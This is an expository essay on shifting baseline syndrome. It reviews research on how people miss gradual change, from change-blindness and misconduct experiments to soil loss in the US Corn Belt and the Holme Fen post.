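Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people in Harbin, in north-eastern China, about a district where nature had declined and then partly recovered, and compared their answers with official measurements. In most cases, contact with nature did not make people's perceptions more accurate. People who took an interest in local nature and spent longer on each visit were more accurate, while those who relied on television and similar media tended to be wrong. If this holds elsewhere, paying attention to a change helps people perceive it accurately more than simply living through it does.

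da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, found no age gap in how people in two communities in north-eastern Brazil thought the supply of medicinal trees had changed. They asked about 210 residents whether each of ten medicinal trees had become more or less common since their childhood or first contact with it. Answers did not differ by age in either place. One of the two forests had changed little in recent decades, so there was not much for its older neighbours to remember. The result from the other, degraded forest is a better counterexample, and the researchers suggest that older people there had kept passing on what they knew. But the trees also grow in household orchards, which may have kept them familiar while the forest thinned. Age did affect how many kinds of medicinal tree people knew. In both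 communities some of the older age groups named more than some of the younger ones, either because knowledge is being lost or because people go on learning.

### Written records and official baselines

Even written records can reflect a shifting baseline, because the people who keep them judge conditions by their own sense of normal. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared historical records of droughts and floods in northern China between 1470 and 1900 with tree rings, which register rainfall independently of human judgment. They sorted both into five levels from severely wet to severely dry. The two series agreed better when the researchers measured each tree-ring value against a window of 20 to 40 years, about one generation, than when they measured it against the average for the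 whole period. This suggests that the record keepers did not judge every year by the same standard. In a simulation, the same pattern appeared when people judged the climate by their own experience, but not when they consulted a shared archive.

Over the whole period, the correlation between the two series was weak, and the best window raised it by only about 5 percent, from 0.19 to 0.20. Within stretches of two centuries, the gain reached about 20 percent, and the best window averaged 33 years. Any slow drift in the tree-ring series could produce a similar gain, because a moving window removes such drift. The study is the only long-run evidence of its kind, and its results are consistent with generational amnesia but don't establish it.

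A window of 33 years is also much longer than the two to eight years in the Twitter data. Both estimates may be right, since a severe drought is more memorable than a cold week. People who compare the present with the average of the previous 33 years would see a rise of 0.03 degrees a year as 0.5 degrees of warming, more than three times as much as against the shorter baseline.

When institutions set a baseline in law or policy, they may do so after most of the damage has happened. Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill argue in *Recovering what?* that this happened in Britain's national parks, and they call it institutional shifting baseline syndrome. Three-quarters of surveyed visitors to the Peak District gave the "naturalness" of its heather moors as a key reason for coming, although grazing, burning and cutting created those moors. Park policies that preserve the familiar scenery also preserve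 the damage, and each new set of visitors learns to see the scenery as wild.

The date of a fixed baseline can decide whether a record shows success or failure. The river at Harbin had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 figure is nearly double that of 2000 but about a fifth lower than that of the 1970s. Both comparisons are accurate, so whoever sets a baseline needs to state its date and the reason for choosing it.

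### Making a gradual change look sudden

People who judge a slow trend by recent experience might respond better to something that either happens or doesn't. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested this after Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton, learned that residents missed skating on the local lake, which now rarely freezes hard enough. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers made the trends in the two sets of data equally strong.

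The lake group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the temperature group, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With records from real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across these experiments, with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), meaning a random member of the lake group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. Changing the graph had a moderate effect, and Grist reports that it persisted even when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

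In a follow-up, the team asked 398 people whether the data contained a point where the pattern clearly changed. Seventy-three percent of the lake group saw one, compared with 56 percent of the temperature group, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, those who saw such a point rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues therefore think yes-or-no data make the impact seem greater partly by creating an "illusion" of a sudden shift.

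The illusion has a little truth in it, because steady warming can make a lake lose its ice faster midway than at either end. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below some threshold, and winters vary around their trend with a standard deviation of one degree. If the trend rises steadily over 80 years from 1.28 degrees below the threshold to 1.28 degrees above it, the chance of freezing falls from 90 to 10 percent. It falls by 16 percentage points in the first twenty years, 24 in each of the next two twenty-year periods, and 16 in the last. But the trend rises at the same rate throughout, so there is no year in which the climate switched.

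Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, defended the method when he told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both graphs show the same warming, and neither leaves out inconvenient years, so the graph of average temperature isn't more honest just because it is harder to react to. The lake is also a fair thing to show because residents cared about skating and lost it.

But accurate data can still leave people with a false belief, and this effect partly depends on one. Someone who thinks the lake changed suddenly around 1980 may look for a cause in that year, and may blame a new factory or a new mayor for a trend that began decades earlier. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had risen more than the temperature group did, although the lake group had seen no temperatures. The experiments show that yes-or-no data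 increase concern, but not that the greater concern is more accurate, because there is no correct rating for the impact on a fictional town.

The same yes-or-no method can also hide a change. A deeper lake that still froze every winter would be recorded as "yes" every year, even through decades of warming. The choice of threshold affects when a change seems to begin, or whether it appears at all. Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication told Grist that yes-or-no graphs could convey urgency but usually lose some of the richness of the data.

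The method seems acceptable if the threshold matters to people for its own sake, if someone chose it before looking at the results, and if the underlying data appear beside it with a stated baseline. Viewers can then see the loss and how fast it actually happened. Some of the effect might disappear once people see that the change was gradual, but nobody appears to have tested how much.

It is also uncertain how much a striking picture changes what people do. Dubey suggested that the study explains the appeal of the climate stripes, a row of bars that turn from blue to red as the world warms. *Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the stripes in two experiments with members of the public. The usual version, which has no labels, did not improve people's estimates of past or future warming or raise their sense of risk, and those who saw it were less willing to act against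 climate change than those who saw no graph. Adding dates and temperatures made people's estimates more accurate, and people rated the labelled version as more helpful and likeable.

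## Laboratory tests of whether gradual change escapes notice

Laboratory experiments can compare people who experience a change gradually with people who experience it all at once. Nobody can make that comparison for a fish stock or a climate, because each changes only once. Experimenters show one group a change in many small steps and another group the same total change in a single step, then count how many people in each group notice or object. If slowness itself hides change, fewer people should notice or object in the group that sees small steps.

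People are more likely to miss a change in a picture when it happens slowly. The evidence that the same is true of misconduct is much weaker, and the best-known study has lost the support of one of its two authors.

### Changes in a picture

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed. In one set an object, such as a chimney, appeared or disappeared, and in the other something changed colour. Some people watched the original picture dissolve into the altered one over 12 seconds. Others saw the original for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Everyone knew that something would change, and they clicked where they thought it had. A separate group saw one picture replace the other instantly, with no blank in between.

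| What changed | Found when instant | Found across a blank screen | Found when gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object | 97% | 57% | 64% |
| A colour | 92% | 41% | 31% |

People found almost every instant change, but they missed about a third of the gradual object changes and more than two-thirds of the gradual colour changes. Psychologists already knew that a brief interruption, such as a blank screen, can hide a large change. In this experiment, a slow change with no interruption was about as hard to find. The difference between the gradual and blank-screen groups could be due to chance for object changes. Colour changes were harder to find when they were gradual, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

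These figures probably overstate how many changes participants saw, because some correct answers could have been guesses. Another group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change. They were right 16 percent of the time for objects and 20 percent for colours. If participants guessed equally well when they missed a gradual change, they saw about 57 percent of the object changes and only 14 percent of the colour changes.

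Simons and colleagues explain this by how attention works. A sudden change makes one spot in the picture flicker, which draws attention to it. A blank screen makes the whole picture flicker, so nothing marks the place that changed. A slow dissolve produces a signal too weak to attract attention, but anyone already looking at the right place can see the change, so the limit is in attention rather than eyesight. The size of the altered area did not reliably affect whether people found the change.

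People may also do worse because they expect a visible change to catch their eye, so they don't try to memorise the picture. One woman in a pilot study realised this wasn't working, so she studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the film ended, and then looked for differences. She had turned a gradual change into an abrupt one by comparing the end with a fixed baseline.

David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, found that people also tend to miss gradual changes in faces, which they usually watch closely. Only 15 percent of observers noticed a gradual change of expression in a single trial, about a third of the rate when an interruption accompanied the change. Observers were still better at noticing changes of expression than colour changes to objects in the same scene.

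### Why people don't notice afterwards

People who miss a change while it happens could still notice that the final picture differs from the first. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) investigated why people don't. In their videos, a large central area, such as the floor of a room, slowly changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. They told participants in advance that parts of the picture might change, but 96.6 percent of the 417 participants failed to report the colour change. The videos also contained three quick changes, but these don't seem to have caused the failures, because people did about as badly without them in the team's earlier work.

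Just after the video, the researchers covered the picture, then showed it again with the area in its first colour, its last colour or a quite different one. Participants said whether the colour matched what they had seen immediately before the cover. They accepted the last colour more often than the first when the cover was plain grey, but accepted the two about equally often when it was a busy cartoon, which disrupts very short-lived visual memories. Even then, they tended to reject the quite different colour, so they weren't just guessing.

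Frey and colleagues conclude that people held a precise memory, which new input soon overwrote, and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to tell yellow from orange. Comparing the two would not have revealed the change, because neither was a precise memory of the beginning. The evidence for this is reasonable but incomplete. The grey and cartoon covers had clearly different effects in the first experiment, with 205 people, but the difference was not statistically significant in the larger second one (*p* = 0.12).

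A photograph of the first frame would make up for both weaknesses without anyone having to become more observant. The same reasoning supports using a fixed baseline to detect larger changes.

### Judging other people's misconduct

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, argued that people overlook a slow slide into dishonesty in the way they overlook a slow change of colour, and cited research on vision in support. They imagined an accountant who would refuse to approve a client's accounts if they suddenly became illegal, but who might approve the same accounts if the client had stretched the rules a little further each year.

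One experiment tested whether gradual change escapes notice by giving 76 people the role of auditor. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of its contents. To approve the estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, passing the 10 percent limit by the fourth round and also reaching $14 in the eleventh.

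Approving an estimate paid 4 percent of its value, but there was a 10 percent chance of a check, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too inaccurate. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents, minus an average fine of 50 cents. Someone who knew the estimate was false had only a slight financial reason to approve it.

In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group 24 percent. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the approval rates were 43 and 12 percent over two rounds. Participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. On these figures, slow inflation raised what people believed by about a dollar, but most of them did not come to believe that a jar held $14.

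Even if the figures were sound, something other than slowness could explain them. Not counting three practice jars, the abrupt group had seen ten accurate estimates and so had learned what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group had seen one accurate estimate followed by increasingly misleading ones, so it may have approved more because it had worse information.

The result now looks doubtful. In a statement last updated on 25 February 2025, on Many Co-Authors' page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Max Bazerman says he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and Bazerman no longer stands by the paper's claims. The statement gives no sample size or effect size, so it doesn't show whether the replication found a weaker effect or none.

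Many Co-Authors is a project that records who handled the data in papers Francesca Gino wrote with others. It lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies in this paper. Bazerman never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data in other papers. Gino denies falsifying data.

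Gradual wrongdoing might still escape notice in some circumstances, but the penny-jar experiments are not good evidence that auditors, regulators or voters miss it.

### Committing misconduct oneself

Other experiments ask whether people do worse things themselves when they get there by small steps. Two of the best-known give opposite answers.

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh and colleagues, 2015) reports one such laboratory test. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over several rounds for small cash prizes. One group could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. A second group earned nothing for two rounds and could then earn $2.50 in the third. For a third group, the prize started at 25 cents and grew each round. Cheating was roughly twice as common when the temptation grew gradually as when it appeared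 abruptly.

The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards don't apply to what they are doing. A student who has already excused a 25-cent lie can use the same excuse for a larger one. But the 73 students were split into three groups of only about 24 each. If cheating doubled from 30 to 60 percent, for instance, the difference would be about seven students.

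Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the reverse in four experiments on bribery, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Players in a bidding game could win an unfair advantage by bribing a public official in one of two ways, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. On the abrupt route, a player could immediately invite the official on a private holiday, which guaranteed an advantage in the rounds that followed. On the gradual route, the player could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and could add the holiday later. Both routes cost the same in total.

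In an experiment with 86 students, Jacobs found that players were more likely to commit severe bribery when they could do it at once than when the route to it was gradual (*We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*). The odds were 4.82 times as high on the abrupt route. If 20 percent of players on the gradual route committed severe bribery, for example, about 55 percent would do so on the abrupt route.

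Part of this difference could arise because players on the gradual route had to agree twice rather than once. If 55 percent of players agreed to each bribe they considered, 55 percent would end up severely corrupt on the abrupt route but only about 30 percent on the gradual one, even if the banquet had no effect on anyone's conscience. Small steps give people more chances to stop, which is easy to overlook when tracing a decline back from its outcome.

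Both findings may be right, because the experiments varied different things. Welsh and colleagues raised the reward for the same kind of cheating, while Köbis and colleagues divided a serious offence into a smaller one and a larger one. The students knew they were cheating and the players knew they were paying bribes, so the experiments are about how people come to tolerate their own behaviour. They provide little evidence about whether people fail to notice gradual change.

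*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) also did not find the expected slide from minor to serious misconduct. The study gave 65 financial controllers and 69 executive MBA students a scenario in which they could overstate earnings. When the chief financial officer was kind and relaxed about targets, participants who had first broken a minor rule were no more likely to misreport than those who had not. When the chief financial officer was unkind and aggressive, those who had broken the minor rule were less likely to misreport. Auditors who assessed the same scenario did not change their estimate of the fraud risk in response to the earlier breach.

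That experiment tests whether one small breach makes a person more willing to commit a different, larger one, and a fraud that grows year by year might work differently. Rose and colleagues cite interviews in which most executives indicted for accounting fraud said they struggled to pinpoint when their misreporting began. This fits a gradual slide, but people facing such charges have an obvious reason to describe their conduct that way, and the comparison leaves out frauds that began with one deliberate lie.

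Small samples and contradictory results are common in this field. Bartoš's *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* analysed 286 statistical results from 99 articles. Their distribution suggests that many would not replicate and that many other studies went unpublished. It is still unclear whether misconduct generally grows by small steps.

### Categories that widen and narrow

People can also lose track of a change because they start applying a word differently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. As the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6 percent, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

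The same thing happened with more serious judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to innocuous ones. Neither warning people about the effect nor instructing and paying them to resist it prevented it. Conversely, when blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed.

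When people widen their concept of a problem, they can miss an improvement, because they keep finding new examples as the problem shrinks. Narrowing the concept is more relevant to creeping normality, because it can hide a problem that is getting worse. Suppose the number of officials who abuse their position rises from 10 to 20 in every 100, by the original standard. If people have meanwhile stopped counting the mildest quarter of cases, they will count only 15 and miss half of the increase. This can happen even if they remember the earlier count of 10 correctly, because that count used a broader standard.

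Levari later argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), that the effect comes from context. Under range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the other items. Suppose colours run from 0 for pure purple to 100 for pure blue. When dots are spread evenly, a dot at 45 is bluer than 45 percent of the others. If 94 percent of the dots come from the purple half, the same dot is bluer than about 85 percent of them, so people are more likely to call it blue.

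On this account, the boundary depends on the mix of recent cases and not on how slowly that mix changed, so a sudden shift should eventually move the boundary as far as a slow one. Concept change can therefore contribute to creeping normality, but it is not evidence that change is harder to notice when it is slow.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tried to reconcile the dot results with the well-known finding that people searching for rare targets tend to miss more of them. They found that the difference depended on feedback. As blue dots became rare, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback, but fewer if they were told after each judgment whether they had been right.

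So we can't safely predict which way a standard will drift from its prevalence data alone. A baggage screener in training may get regular feedback, but nobody supplies the correct answer to whether a minister's conduct was improper. A written definition would help, though people's reading of it may also change. A stronger safeguard is to have the same judges classify a shuffled mix of old and new cases without knowing the dates. If they now accept old cases that earlier judges counted as abuses, the standard has moved.

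### From seconds to decades

The explanation for the picture experiments does not literally apply to changes over decades. A flicker draws attention only if it happens within a fraction of a second. Nobody sees a forest thin or a town lose half its jobs as movement, whether it takes five years or thirty-four, so the lack of a flicker can't explain why the slower decline might get less notice. A factory closing on a particular day may draw attention in a loosely similar way, while the same number of workers retiring one by one does not. The vision experiments don't test this analogy.

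The results on memory are more likely to carry over. To notice a slow change, a person needs a precise enough record of how things were at the start. If people's memories are already too imprecise after 16 seconds, they are unlikely to become more precise over a longer period, and evidence from weather and fisheries suggests that people's standards do shift over years. However, colours are unusually hard to remember exactly. People may remember the number of shops on their street, or the price of their first house, much better than a shade of yellow.

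Societies also have advantages that the participants lacked. The people in these experiments worked alone, without notes, and had no particular reason to care about the colour of a floor. In Frey and colleagues' study, up to 14 of the 417 participants may have noticed the slow change. The same share of a town of 10,000 would be more than 300 people, who could tell everyone else. A society can therefore notice a change that almost all its members miss, provided that those who notice speak up and others believe them.

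A better experiment would last for months and use something people care about. Participants could receive a weekly figure, such as their household's energy costs or the waiting time at a local clinic. The figure would drift for some participants and jump by the same total amount for others. Half of each group would see the first figure printed beside the latest one, and everyone would regularly report whether things had changed and whether they accepted the change. If only people without the first figure missed the drift, the problem would be memory, and a printed baseline would largely solve it. If people who saw both figures still accepted the drift more readily than the jump, slowness would be making the change more tolerable even when people noticed it.

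## Soil loss: harvests that rose while the soil thinned

Farmers weigh their harvest every year but seldom measure the depth of their soil. The harvest is a yearly flow from a stock of soil, so it can grow for decades while the soil gets thinner. American farmers now grow more than five times as much corn per acre as they did in the 1930s, though many of their fields have lost topsoil since then. Better seed and fertilizer have more than made up for the loss.

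Better seed and fertilizer could hide even a large loss of soil. *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt* (Thaler, Larsen and Yu, 2021) estimates that missing topsoil lowers yields in the main corn-growing region of the Midwest by about 6 percent. That damage built up over roughly 160 years of farming. If seed and fertilizer improve yields by 1.5 percent a year, they make up for the whole loss in about four years.

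Weather also makes the damage hard to detect. Spread evenly over 160 years, the damage is about 0.04 percent of the harvest a year. If weather causes harvests to vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent, then by the detection formula for yearly readings, detecting the damage would take about two centuries, even if seed and fertilizer did not improve.

One way around this is to estimate what farmers must add to keep yields up. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, describes a study of southern Iowa that compared the land's productive capacity in 1974 with its expected capacity in 2020 and estimated the extra inputs farmers would need as erosion continued. But farmers also buy more fertilizer to grow more, so rising fertilizer use doesn't prove that soil is disappearing. Comparing eroded and intact parts of the same field in the same year is a clearer test,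 because both parts have the same weather, seed and management.

### Five tons per acre

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) assigns each soil a loss tolerance, or T value. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, defines it as the most soil an acre can lose each year while staying productive indefinitely. T values range from 1 ton on shallow soils to 5 tons on deep ones. *The “Tolerable” Erosion Myth*, published by EWG, a campaign group that wants stricter limits, reports that about 70 percent of Iowa's soils have the 5-ton limit.

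Five US tons are 4,536 kg and an acre is 4,047 square metres, so the limit allows a loss of 1.12 kg per square metre. Quarrier, Kwang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-agricultural soil erosion rates in the midwestern United States*, use an average soil density of 1,120 kg per cubic metre, which gives

1.12 kg/m² ÷ 1,120 kg/m³ = 0.001 m, or 1 mm a year

A slightly denser soil, at 1,250 kg per cubic metre, would lose 0.9 mm a year instead of about 1 mm. Either loss is thinner than a dime and too small to see in a season. Over a 40-year career, a farmer would lose about 4 cm. If no new soil formed, a layer 25 cm deep would last 250 to 280 years.

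New soil adds very little to that. Quarrier and colleagues sampled hilltops in 14 unploughed native prairies. Cosmic rays slowly create a rare form of beryllium in quartz near the surface, and where erosion is slow, the quartz stays there longer and accumulates more of it. From this the team calculated that the hilltops had eroded at a median rate of 0.04 mm a year over thousands of years. The prairies still have thick, dark soil, so soil must have formed at least roughly as fast as it eroded. At that rate 1 cm forms in 250 years, and the 25 cm layer would last 260 years instead of 250.

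The measurements are rough. At one site the plausible range is 0.001 to 0.1 mm a year, and erosion equals soil formation only where the soil's thickness is constant. But even the fastest of the 14 hilltops eroded at 0.11 mm a year, about a ninth of the tolerated rate. The stronger objection is that thickness isn't the same as fertility. Farmers can rebuild dark topsoil from the subsoil by ploughing less and growing grass, without waiting for new mineral soil to form.

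The tolerance figure dates from before anyone could make such measurements. The soil scientist Dwight Smith introduced the idea of an annual limit in 1941, according to a history by USDA ARS, the department's research agency. Quarrier and colleagues point out that scientists could then only speculate about how fast soil forms. In the 1950s, researchers proposed limits of 4.5 to 7 tons for deep soils in Illinois and Iowa, based mainly on how much productivity fell with each inch of topsoil lost. On a deep soil, losing an inch makes little difference to the harvest until much of the soil has gone, so this method allows the fastest losses where the most soil remains.

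EWG reports that L. C. Johnson, a retired soil conservation specialist, challenged the idea of tolerable erosion in 1987. LibreTexts' *Tolerable Soil Loss* explains that USDA uses tolerable erosion limits to decide which farming practices qualify for its cost-sharing programmes, so a farmer can meet the official standard and still use up the soil.

### Missing topsoil in the Corn Belt

Few people recorded the depth of Midwestern soil before farming began, so Thaler, Larsen and Yu looked for places where the topsoil had gone completely (*Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA*, 2020). Topsoil is dark because it contains a lot of organic carbon, while the subsoil beneath is paler. The researchers chose 759 bare, ploughed fields from satellite images and used USDA soil samples to work out which colours meant exposed subsoil. Given one spot with topsoil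 and one with exposed subsoil, their model correctly identified which was which 75 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the site.

They then compared soil colour with the shape of the land. Pale soil was concentrated on rounded hilltops, and the more sharply a hilltop curved, the more likely it was to have lost its topsoil. Detailed elevation maps exist for most of the Corn Belt, so the team used this relationship to estimate losses across about 375,000 square kilometres. They concluded that 35 percent of the cultivated area, plus or minus 11 percentage points, had no topsoil left, and that this loss cost $2.8 billion a year.

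The extrapolation is the weakest step. The fields cover only 210 square kilometres, or 0.06 percent of the region. They also had to be freshly ploughed for the soil to be visible, which leaves out farmers who don't plough and may have lost less soil. The yield estimate is even less direct, because it relies on older research for the effect of severe erosion on corn and soybeans. If all of the 6 percent loss comes from the 35 percent of land without topsoil, that land yields about 17 percent less than it would with topsoil.

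Other soil scientists disagreed about the result. Michelle Wander of the University of Illinois told MPR News (*New evidence shows fertile soil gone from Midwestern farms*, 2021) that the study probably overestimates the loss because of its assumptions, and that some topsoil may have been mixed into the layers below. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Nation’s Corn Belt Has Lost a Third of Its Topsoil*, the agronomist Andrea Basche thought 35 percent was a little high, while Rick Cruse of Iowa State University found it reasonable. Thaler suspected it was too low, since a field with only one centimetre of topsoil left still counts as having topsoil.

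In 2019 USDA had estimated that none of these fields had lost all their topsoil. That is much harder to believe than 35 percent, because USDA's surveyors examined small patches and assumed they represented larger areas. A sample from the foot of a hill could be used to represent a hilltop that had lost its topsoil. Anna Cates, Minnesota's soil health specialist, told MPR News that the true share might be 20 or 40 percent, but that the hills had certainly lost a lot of topsoil.

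A later study measured the loss on the ground. Isaac Larsen, one of the researchers, had been to a wedding at a Minnesota church and noticed that the surrounding cornfield was a few feet lower than the churchyard, which nobody had ever ploughed. According to UMass Amherst's *Midwestern US has Lost 57.6 Billion Metric Tons of Soil*, this led the team to survey the edges of 20 surviving prairies, measuring the drop from prairie to field every few inches. *Rates of Historical Anthropogenic Soil Erosion in the Midwestern United States* (Thaler, Kwang and colleagues, 2022) reports drops of 4 to 69 cm. The median erosion rate was 1.9 mm a year, nearly twice the tolerable rate. At that rate, a field loses about 30 cm of soil in 160 years.

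This is better evidence than soil colour because the prairie is a fixed baseline. But the study covers only 20 sites, and its estimate for the whole region is uncertain, at 1.8 mm, give or take 1.2. Much of the eroded soil is also probably buried in the hollows of the same fields, so the hilltops have lost more than the region as a whole. Neither study shows when the soil moved. Hannah Birgé, a soil scientist at The Nature Conservancy, expected Nebraska farmers to reply that most of it was lost between the 1920s and the 1940s.

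### From indestructible soil to the Dust Bowl

Some American scientists had worried about erosion for decades before the government acted. Hugh Bennett, a young soil surveyor at USDA, noticed in Virginia in 1905 that rain was removing soil in thin sheets from whole fields, leaving no gullies to attract attention. In 1908 the geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned of "soil wastage" at a White House conference. A year later Bennett's chief, Milton Whitney of the Bureau of Soils, wrote that the soil "is the one indestructible, immutable asset that the Nation possesses." USDA's biography of Bennett says the bureau was not ready to accept that erosion was a serious problem.

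Bennett kept trying, complaining in *Soil Erosion: A National Menace* (1928) that the country had national associations to preserve wild flowers but none to preserve the soil. He also remarked that people outside farming seldom gave the matter serious thought, according to *Hugh Hammond Bennett Quotes*, a collection from the USDA's Natural Resources Conservation Service.

During the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, drought and wind stripped soil from ploughed land on the Great Plains. The government set up a Soil Erosion Service under Bennett in 1933, and Congress created the permanent Soil Conservation Service in 1935. The dust storms helped make this happen, as did the public works money available during the Depression. Several agencies competed for that money, and USDA's history of the service says Bennett's plan was by no means certain to win.

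The disaster also drew more attention to erosion by wind than to erosion by ploughs. Wind had removed soil from the dry plains in clouds that everyone could see. In the Corn Belt, ploughs kept moving soil downhill by a millimetre or two a year, and no comparable event ever made that visible.

Whitney's mistake was mostly a failure to detect the loss. His bureau had surveyors in the field, and he had heard the warnings, but he believed that soil could not wear out, so he had little reason to check whether it was. Farmers' baselines may have moved as well, since someone who took over a farm with pale hilltops never saw them dark. The soil studies didn't cover farmers' perceptions, so this remains a guess.

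More recently, the main problem has been a failure to act. Cates says farmers already know that their eroded hilltops produce less. Jon Judson, an Iowa farmer who owns a patch of original prairie, told Smithsonian magazine that most people want to look after their land but may not change their methods unless they benefit soon.

A farmer can see the whole change and still have a financial reason to accept it. The estimated loss of $2.8 billion a year is about $30 for each acre of the region. If the damage built up evenly over 160 years, one more year of erosion lowers every later year's income by about 19 cents an acre. At 5 percent interest, that permanent loss is worth about $4 today, so a farmer who fully understood erosion might refuse to spend $10 an acre to prevent that year's erosion. The estimate leaves out harm to rivers, and each millimetre of erosion probably costs more when little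 topsoil is left.

Payments do change how farmers use their land. Since 1985, the Conservation Reserve Program has paid farmers to stop farming vulnerable land for 10 to 15 years, and according to Birgé, more farmers apply than the program can afford to pay.

### The Holme Post

Engineers were draining the deep, wet peat of Holme Fen in eastern England to create farmland, and a landowner expected the ground to sink as it dried. According to Natural England (2024), the landowner had a post pushed into the peat until its top was level with the surface, so that any sinking would be visible. The restoration project Great Fen dates the present cast-iron post to 1851 and says it stands on an oak pile driven down to the clay, so it stayed in place as the peat sank. About four metres of the post are now above ground.

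The post lets visitors compare today's ground with that of 1851 without instruments or statistics. The surface fell nine inches (23 cm) a year just after drainage and had dropped 12 feet (3.7 metres) by 1955, according to Capturing Cambridge's *Holme Fen*. It has fallen only a few tens of centimetres since. Someone who began measuring in 1955 would have seen a slow decline and missed more than nine-tenths of the loss.

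But the post measures only one spot, which now lies in a nature reserve. UKCEH (2022), a British research centre, reports that deep peat under drained cropland still typically sinks by 1 to 2 cm a year. At that rate, it would have sunk roughly 0.7 to 1.4 metres since 1955. The post's measurements also don't show what caused the sinking. Peat shrinks as it dries, but wind, fire, digging and harvesting also remove it, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

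It did not stop the loss either. The landowner had foreseen the sinking and drained the fen anyway, because dry peat made fertile farmland. Great Fen's *Peat loss in my lifetime* says that farmers began growing crops on many areas of deep peat only in the Second World War, when the government wanted more home-grown food. By then the post had been standing for almost ninety years. Maps from the early 1970s showed peat 4 metres deep across much of Holme Fen, but by 2010 it was nearer 2 or 3 metres.

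### The National Resources Inventory

In the United States, USDA's National Resources Inventory covers the whole country, but it mostly calculates erosion instead of measuring how far the ground has sunk. Surveyors record how people use and farm the land at sample points, and equations convert these records into expected losses to water and wind. The 1977 inventory estimated that about a third of cropland was losing more than 5 tons of soil per acre a year, with 23 percent of cropland losing that much to water and 10 percent to wind.

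The water equations descend from work in the 1940s, including a formula in the same 1941 paper by Smith that introduced the tolerance:

*A* = *C* × *S*^1.4 × *L*^0.6 × *P*

Here *A* is the soil lost per unit of area, *S* the steepness of the slope and *L* its length. *C* accounts for soil, weather and crops, and *P* for conservation practices. Doubling the steepness multiplies the loss by about 2.6. The top of a hill is nearly level, so *S* is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no erosion there.

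Ploughing does the most damage in exactly those places. A plough moves more soil downhill than uphill, and the difference grows with the slope. On an even slope, soil arriving from above replaces what leaves. On a rounded hilltop the ground gets steeper in every direction, so more leaves than arrives:

erosion rate = *D* × curvature

*D* measures how readily soil moves. Quarrier and colleagues estimate that it was 0.005 square metres a year before farming, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 in neighbouring fields. Where the slope steepens by one percentage point per metre, a field with a *D* of 0.2 loses 2 mm of soil a year, compared with 0.05 mm before farming. The inventory leaves this process out. Thaler, Kwang and colleagues think that is why its estimate of current erosion is only a third of their historical average.

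Some of that gap could be real improvement, because the two figures cover different periods. In the inventory, the share of cropland eroding faster than the tolerable rate fell from 40 percent in 1982 to 28 percent in 2007. Monitoring may have helped by showing officials where to direct money, but the fall also coincided with payments to retire vulnerable land, and there is no similar country without an inventory for comparison.

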